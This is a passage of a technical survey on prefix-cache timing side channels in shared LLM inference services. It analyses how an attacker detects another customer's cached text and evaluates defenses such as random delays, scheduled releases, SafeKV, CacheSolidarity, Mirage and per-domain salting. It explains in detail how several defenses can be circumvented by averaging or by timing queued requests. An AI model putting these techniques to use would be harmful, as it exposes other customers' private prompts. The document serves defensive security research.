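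OpenRouter does not appear to have published a fix. Fahey reported his findings to OpenRouter in November 2025 and sent a draft of the paper in December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after he gave it access. About eight months later, Sun and colleagues still found cache hits between accounts. OpenRouter's June 2026 documentation describes sending related requests to the same provider to increase cache hits, and OpenRouter can use the prompt cache key to do this. This routing does not by itself separate one customer's cache entries from another's.

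## What it costs to lower the bound

When the engine finds text in its cache that another customer sent, it saves work but also leaks information. To limit the leak, a provider can disguise when replies arrive or restrict which text customers share. Both methods give up some of the time or computation that sharing saves. Several published defenses give up only a little, but their evaluations measure only what the reply to the probe itself reveals.

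### Random delays

The simplest disguise is to add a random delay to every reply, so that the response times of hits and misses overlap and Bob makes more mistakes. Addagada tried this in a simulation where a hit takes 5 milliseconds and a miss takes 50. Random delays with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds reduced the success rate of a timing version of PromptPeek from 100% to below 1%. They had no effect on InputSnatch, an attack that fills in an unknown field of a known template, because the simulation modeled that attack as checking the cache's contents directly.

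The low figure for PromptPeek is misleading because the simulated attacker recognizes a match only if two series of delays have a correlation of at least 0.85. Noise can push the correlation below that level while each reply remains informative. If Bob answers "cached" whenever a reply takes less than 27.5 milliseconds, he is right 87% of the time, an advantage of 0.74.

Bob can reduce the noise further by averaging. If *k* replies carry the same signal and each gets its own random delay, averaging them divides the standard deviation of the delay by √*k*. He can't repeat the probe, because it leaves its own cache entry, but he can measure the same saving many times from the requests queued behind the probe.

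Sun and Xiao derive a minimum for Bob's advantage in this situation. He sends *k* short requests in the step before the probe and *k* in the step after it, then compares the average arrival times of the two groups of replies. If the probe misses, the second group is ready later by a shift *s*. When the provider adds independent Gaussian delays with standard deviation σ, his advantage is at least

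2Φ( *s* / (2√(σ<sub>e</sub><sup>2</sup> + 2σ<sup>2</sup>/*k*)) ) − 1

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies less than *x* standard deviations above its mean, and σ<sub>e</sub> is the standard deviation of the engine's own noise. Each group's average contributes σ<sup>2</sup>/*k* to the variance. As *k* grows, the added delays cancel out and only the engine's noise remains.

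The table applies the formula to a shift of 69 milliseconds, which is about what a 1,024-token hit produced on an idle engine. It leaves out the engine's own noise.

| Requests in each group | Minimum advantage with σ = 20 ms | σ needed to bring this minimum down to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 194 ms |
| 4 | 0.985 | 388 ms |
| 8 | 0.999 | 549 ms |

The service cannot send a reply before computing it, so the average delay has to be even larger. To keep about 98% of Gaussian delays above zero, the average must be at least twice the standard deviation, which is more than a second in the last row. Rate limits help somewhat because Bob has to send both groups and the probe in one burst.

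Exponential delays are even less effective against an attacker who looks at the earliest reply in each group instead of the average. The shortest of *k* exponential delays with mean μ has a mean of only μ/*k*, and Bob's advantage is at least

1 − *e*<sup>−*ks*/(2μ)</sup>

With eight requests in each group, μ has to be 38 times the shift to bring this minimum down to 0.1.

Sun and Xiao also added exponentially distributed delays to timings they had recorded on an idle engine, where the shifts ranged from 10 to 312 milliseconds. Against an attacker who averaged the replies, cutting the advantage to 0.1 took mean delays of 9 to 16 times the shift, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply. Every customer would wait that long for every reply, while prefix caching typically saves a fraction of a second.

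They also tested Addagada's 20-millisecond noise on recordings made under realistic traffic. The noise lowered the advantage to between 0.41 and 0.95 when the attacker used the gaps between replies to work out which ones came from the same engine step. But when the attacker used the regular rhythm of the steps instead, the advantage was at least 0.987 at loads up to half the engine's capacity.

The formulas assume independent delays. A provider could instead shift all replies after a certain moment by a common random amount, which averaging would not remove. Sun and Xiao leave open how well that would work.

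### Releasing replies on a schedule

A provider can also fix the times at which replies leave. Askarov, Zhang and Myers developed a general method for this, predictive mitigation, in two papers from 2010 and 2011. The system uses public information to predict when each output will be ready, and releases it at that time. If the output is not ready, the prediction has failed, and the system spaces later releases further apart. Only failed predictions give an observer information, and they become rarer as the schedule slows down.

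In an invented example, the system starts with one release per second and doubles the interval after every failure. The first *n* failures take at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 seconds, so at most 16 can happen in a day. Each failure happens at one of at most 86,400 moments or not at all, so it can reveal at most about 16.4 bits. The schedule can therefore leak at most about 262 bits a day. If an output every second could be either early or late, the limit would be 86,400 bits a day.

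This does little for Alice, because a limit on the total number of bits doesn't control which bits leak, and whether her contract is in the cache is a single bit. If the schedule expects a hit and Bob's probe misses, he learns the answer from the first failed prediction, with the total still far below 262 bits.

For a single probe, Sun and Xiao give a more relevant limit. If no prediction fails, Bob sees the same schedule whether or not the text is cached, so his advantage is at most the probability of a failure after a hit plus the probability of a failure after a miss. The same sum limits how much sooner he can get his reply after a hit, so a schedule that protects Alice well also gives him almost no benefit from sharing.

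They applied the method to their recorded timings, using a predictor that knew exactly which requests the attacker would send. At its most cautious setting, the method kept the attacker's advantage below 0.1 for texts of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens on an idle engine. But replies after a hit arrived 10 to 12 milliseconds later than with salting, which allows no sharing. Under realistic traffic, the guaranteed bound on the advantage fell to 0.1 in only two of eight settings, and in those two, replies came more than half a second later than with salting.

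A simpler schedule releases the outputs of each engine step at a fixed deadline, set to the step's usual duration plus a margin. Sun and Xiao tried this with a program that repeats the main calculations of an 8-billion-parameter model. The advantage was 0.98 without a margin and 0.55 with a 2% margin. Steps run faster after the idle time that a hit leaves, so they miss their deadlines less often.

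With a margin of 5%, they could no longer detect the hit. But in a second run, where no release missed its deadline, the advantage was still 0.19 to 0.57 at three of four margins. The timer that triggered each release overshot by an amount that depended on how long the processor had been idle, though the difference averaged only about 10 microseconds.

### Sharing only text that seems safe

Another approach keeps sensitive text out of the shared cache instead of changing the timing. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) present SafeKV, which treats every new block as private to the customer who created it. A detector examines the text in the background and releases the block for sharing only if it finds nothing sensitive.

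The detector first searches for fixed patterns such as email addresses, which takes about 0.1 milliseconds. A small language model then checks the text in a little over 100 milliseconds. If its result is uncertain, the large model that serves the customers makes the final check, using the earlier conversation as context. Fewer than 8% of requests reach this third stage. Customers do not have to wait for the result, so a slow check only delays sharing.

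Chu and colleagues report that attackers could not reliably tell cache hits from misses in more than 94% of the periods they tested. SafeKV processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as many tokens per second as a system with a separate cache for each user. In conversations on DeepSeek-R1, separate caches increased the time to first token by 118% compared with unrestricted sharing, while SafeKV increased it by 34%.

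The protection depends on the detector. On ordinary prompts with personal data, the small model was right about 97% of the time, but on longer prompts with more context its accuracy fell to roughly 50%. The large model did much better on these, but it receives only the cases where the small model has low confidence, so it can't correct the small model's confident mistakes. The detector also looks mainly for personal data, so it may miss a paragraph about an unannounced merger that contains no names or numbers, even if that is the part of Alice's contract she most wants to protect.

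SafeKV has a second safeguard for such mistakes. It divides the number of different users of a block by the number of hits, and uses this ratio to decide whether to make the block private again. Chu and colleagues describe the trigger in two incompatible ways. In their design, the ratio must rise above a threshold for a block that previously had a single user, but in their security analysis it must fall below a threshold. Under either rule, Bob may have his answer before the system reacts.

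Sun and Xiao object to selective sharing more generally. Anyone can still test for text that the system considers harmless, and that text can reveal something private. If a program looks up public documents to answer Alice's question, the choice of documents reveals what she asked about.

#### A private cache after a shared opening

Addagada's system, KVGov, uses a block's position in the prompt to decide whether customers can share it. KVGov calculates a secret salt for each customer. In its basic form, it adds the salt to the first block, which prevents all sharing between customers. In a variant, it adds the salt only at the first block where customers' prompts differ, so everyone can share the standard instructions at the start of a prompt while the rest stays private.

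Addagada estimates that this variant would keep 93% of the benefit of caching for a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones. The first token would take about 41 milliseconds, compared with 33 for a complete hit and 150 for a miss. With only 1,500 shared tokens, the variant would keep 63% of the benefit. Addagada extrapolated these figures from the measurements on the A100. vLLM would need a new setting to start the salt partway through a prompt.

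Addagada says that salting the shared blocks too would not take away any of the attacker's abilities, because those blocks are the same for every customer, but this is true only if every customer uses them. Sun and Xiao point out that Bob can still test whether somebody has recently used a particular template. He learns almost nothing if the template belongs to a widely used coding agent, but if it belongs to a single clinic's intake form, he learns that the clinic has just seen a patient.

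### Reacting to suspicious requests

Some defenses rely on how customers use the text rather than on its content. CacheSolidarity, by Pennas and colleagues, stores the customer who created each block and a warning flag with that block. If another customer's prompt starts the same way as a prompt from Alice but then differs, the system flags the last block they share. From then on, other customers can reuse her blocks only up to the flag, while Alice can still reuse all of them.

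CacheSolidarity's checks add about 0.007 milliseconds per request. Pennas and colleagues report up to 70% more cache reuse and up to 30% lower latency than with a separate cache for each user. In one test, an attacker tried 20 values, including the correct one, for a secret in the middle of a prompt. The request with the correct value stood out clearly on an ordinary engine, but all 20 requests looked the same with CacheSolidarity.

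Pennas and colleagues name two cases their system does not cover. It cannot protect the first block of a prompt, because no earlier block exists to flag. It also cannot protect a secret that an attacker guesses correctly on the first attempt, unless the preceding block is already flagged. They consider the second case a problem mainly when there are few possible secrets. But Bob already has a copy of Alice's contract and only wants to know whether she sent it, so his first attempt is always correct.

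Sun and Xiao confirmed this. With the protection permanently on, requests queued around the probe revealed the first hit between customers with an advantage of about 0.98. The flags also turned out to be a channel of their own. A request from Alice can leave a flag, and its position determines how much of a later request hits the cache. Bob could read this from his own requests with an advantage of 0.97. (Sun and Xiao first corrected a fault in the public code, which left old flags in place when the engine reused a block for other text.)

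#### Mirage

Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, combines monitoring with delay. It keeps a score for each sensitive prefix. The score rises by 1 whenever somebody sends a new continuation and shrinks by 0.5% every second. One new continuation is within the limit, but if a second follows soon afterwards, Mirage starts to disguise the replies to all requests under that prefix.

The defense holds back the first token until the time by which about 97% of recent misses would have produced theirs. It then delays all later tokens by the same amount. If it held back only the first token, the next ones would pile up and arrive in a burst, which would reveal the delay.

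Yan and Zhang also tried delaying each hit by the time of a randomly chosen recent miss. This added 10 milliseconds on average instead of 35, but a classifier could still tell hits from misses, scoring 0.67 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the longer delay, it scored 0.53.

In tests with three models, Mirage reduced the success rates of three published attacks from as high as 92% to between 0% and 0.4%. A legitimate first request under a sensitive prefix took 150 milliseconds, about the same as without protection, while a request during an attack took 418 milliseconds. Because the engine still reuses the cached text, Mirage handled about 1.6 times as many requests per second under heavy load as a system with separate caches.

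The main drawback is delay for honest customers who share a sensitive prefix. If Mirage keeps one score for everybody, a group of doctors asking different questions about the same record looks like an attack. In a test of this kind, it delayed 93% of legitimate requests, typically from 25 to 87 milliseconds. A simulation with a separate score for each user showed no such delays, but an attacker with several accounts then has several scores.

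Yan and Zhang convert the classifier's score of 0.53 into a leak of at most 0.06 bits per disguised reply, and use that figure to calculate the minimum number of requests an attack needs. But a classifier's result is only a lower bound on the leak. On the largest model, another classifier scored 0.63, which would be 0.26 bits by the same calculation. An attacker would then need only about a quarter as many replies.

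Mirage also lets Bob's first probe through unchanged, so he can still check for a contract he already has. An operator can set it to disguise the first request as well, but every legitimate request under a sensitive prefix then takes 417 milliseconds instead of 150. Yan and Zhang rely on the engine to discard the victim's text while an attacker waits between guesses for the score to drop. This argument is weaker if the provider promises a minimum lifetime for cache entries.

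Mirage may have a more basic problem. While it holds back a reply, the processor continues with other requests at full speed. Yan and Zhang count this as a benefit, since no computing time is lost. But the time saved by a hit may still reach the requests queued behind it, because Mirage delays them only if they too fall under a locked prefix. This is an inference from the design, because Sun and Xiao did not test Mirage. They did consider an ideal defense that makes the reply to the probe look exactly like a miss and leaves the scheduling unchanged. Their attack does not use that reply, so it would keep its advantage of 0.96 to 0.99.

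### Why a benefit is also a signal

These defenses fail for the same reason. Bob benefits from Alice's text only if it improves something he receives, such as by making his reply faster or his bill lower. He can then use that improvement to find out that she sent the text.

Sun and Xiao turn this into a theorem. Suppose *k* other accounts have sent a certain text, and nobody can detect whether any one of them sent it with an advantage above ε. Let *R* be the difference between the best and the worst result Bob could get, for example the longest time he would wait before giving up. The average benefit he gets from the other accounts' copies of the text is then at most

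*R* × *k* × ε

The theorem mainly assumes that Bob's account stays within the rate limits for which the provider guarantees ε, and that the other accounts don't reveal the secret through their own behavior. Their answers must therefore have a fixed length, and their later requests must not depend on the content of earlier answers. The provider may use any method of scheduling, caching or delaying replies, and may treat accounts differently.

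The proof resembles the one for the limit on Bob's guesses, except that the text is replaced one account at a time. Replacing the text in one account's requests with random text of the same length changes the distribution of everything Bob sees by at most ε. After *k* replacements, nobody else has the text, so Bob can no longer benefit from it, and the distribution has changed by at most *k* × ε. The average of a result that varies by at most *R* changes by at most *R* times the change in the distribution, which here is at most *k* × ε × *R*.

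Suppose Bob never waits longer than one second. To save him an average of 117 milliseconds by sharing text that only Alice has sent, the service must allow an advantage of at least 0.117. If 100 other accounts have sent the text, an advantage of about 0.001 for each could be enough in principle. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out sharing popular text while revealing little about any one customer, but it also doesn't show that a mechanism can do this. On an ordinary engine, the advantage is close to 1 even for the smallest benefit Sun and Xiao tested.

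One method that tries to limit leakage comes from cloud storage. The service shares a text only after a secret, randomly chosen number of accounts have sent it. A single probe then reveals little, since Bob doesn't know whether Alice's request brought the count to that number. But he can send the text from enough of his own accounts to ensure the service shares it. If he also knows when Alice will send her request, he can detect her cache hit through the requests queued behind it.

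If ε is zero, Bob's benefit is also zero. No customer within the rate limits can then gain anything from another customer's text, no matter how the provider hides the hits. Sun and Xiao leave open whether a provider could give the benefit to customers above those limits and still hide it from everyone else.

### Reaching zero leakage by padding

A provider could still save itself some work. Sun and Xiao describe a design that runs a simulated scheduler alongside the real engine. The simulation receives the same requests but treats every cache hit on another customer's text as a miss. It assigns each step a fixed duration, long enough for the step to finish without that hit.

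The real engine runs the same batches but skips any work whose results are already cached. It then waits until the simulated step ends, and releases the outputs, usage reports and bills according to the simulation. Since the simulation never uses matches between customers, everything Bob receives has the same distribution as it would on a service without sharing.

The proof applies to a single copy of the engine and requires that no step overruns its fixed duration, that releases are exact, and that each answer depends only on its own request. The version of vLLM that Sun and Xiao used does not meet the last condition. The provider gains idle processor time, which saves electricity. But it has to keep the processor's clock speed fixed, because idle time would otherwise make later steps faster.

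Because the provider doesn't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, it has to allow for the longest plausible duration. It has to do this in every step that could contain a hit, since waiting longer only when there was a hit would reveal the hit. The total added delay therefore grows with time, while the savings grow with the number of hits.

For example, a full step took about 156 milliseconds in the experiments, and a 1,024-token hit saved 68 milliseconds. If the provider knows a step's duration to within 0.77%, it has to add up to 1.2 milliseconds to each step. After 57 steps, or about nine seconds, the added time equals the saving from one hit. Sun and Xiao put this break-even point between 0.4 and 50 seconds, depending on how precisely the provider can predict durations.

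This kind of padding is provably unavoidable for designs that keep the engine's usual order and only insert pauses or hold back outputs, as long as a constant supply of prompts fills every step. The proof does not cover designs that change the order of requests. A provider that can predict durations more accurately needs less padding.

### Separate caches for each trust domain

Salting avoids all of this by preventing cache hits between trust domains, so there is no saving to hide. The calculation takes little time; Addagada measured about 1.3 microseconds per request. Salting does not hide the ordinary load that one customer's requests place on another's, and it does not change how the batch affects the numbers in an answer.

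The main drawback of lowering the bound is lost cache reuse, which depends on how much text customers have in common. Chu and colleagues measured how much of the cache reuse in three public datasets happened within one user's requests and how much happened across different users.

| Dataset | Reuse within one user | Reuse between users |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT conversations | 7.1% | 25.5% |
| Multi-turn chat | 31.5% | 9.5% |
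| Prompt Multitasks | 0% | 63.1% |

Separate caches eliminate the reuse between users shown in the last column. The loss is modest for long conversations, where most reuse comes from a user's own earlier messages, but short tasks that all start with the same instructions lose all their reuse. Model size also matters. In another test by Chu and colleagues, separate caches increased the time to first token by 2% to 9% with a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8% to 39% with a 70-billion-parameter model.

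Spare capacity may matter even more. Yan and Zhang had 64 customers share one sensitive opening on a single server. At 8 requests per second, the time to first token was 86 milliseconds with a shared cache and 88 with separate ones. At 16 requests per second, it was 542 milliseconds with a shared cache, 611 with Mirage, and 1,858 with separate caches, where the repeated computation overloaded the processor. A provider that measures the delay from salting on a lightly loaded server could therefore badly underestimate the delay on a busy one.

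Sun and Xiao recommend one salt for each trust domain, chosen by whoever knows where the boundaries are. For example, a relay with pooled credentials should send the engine a separate value for each customer to use as a salt. A company could do the same for each department or session, although each finer division gives up more reuse. By the theorem above, no disguise can restore that reuse to customers without some leakage. Sun and Xiao conclude that a provider that wants to share text across trust domains should make sharing an explicit choice and state the leak.

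Much of the lost reuse comes from text that is not secret, such as the standard instructions of coding agents. In *KeyPooling*, Sun and colleagues modeled the overhead of isolation at only 1.7% to 2.5% when the split follows public prefixes. The figure comes from a model rather than a running service, and it depends on how much traffic starts with such prefixes. A hit on the public instructions could still reveal to Bob that somebody had recently used a certain agent, but it would reveal nothing about the contract that came after them.
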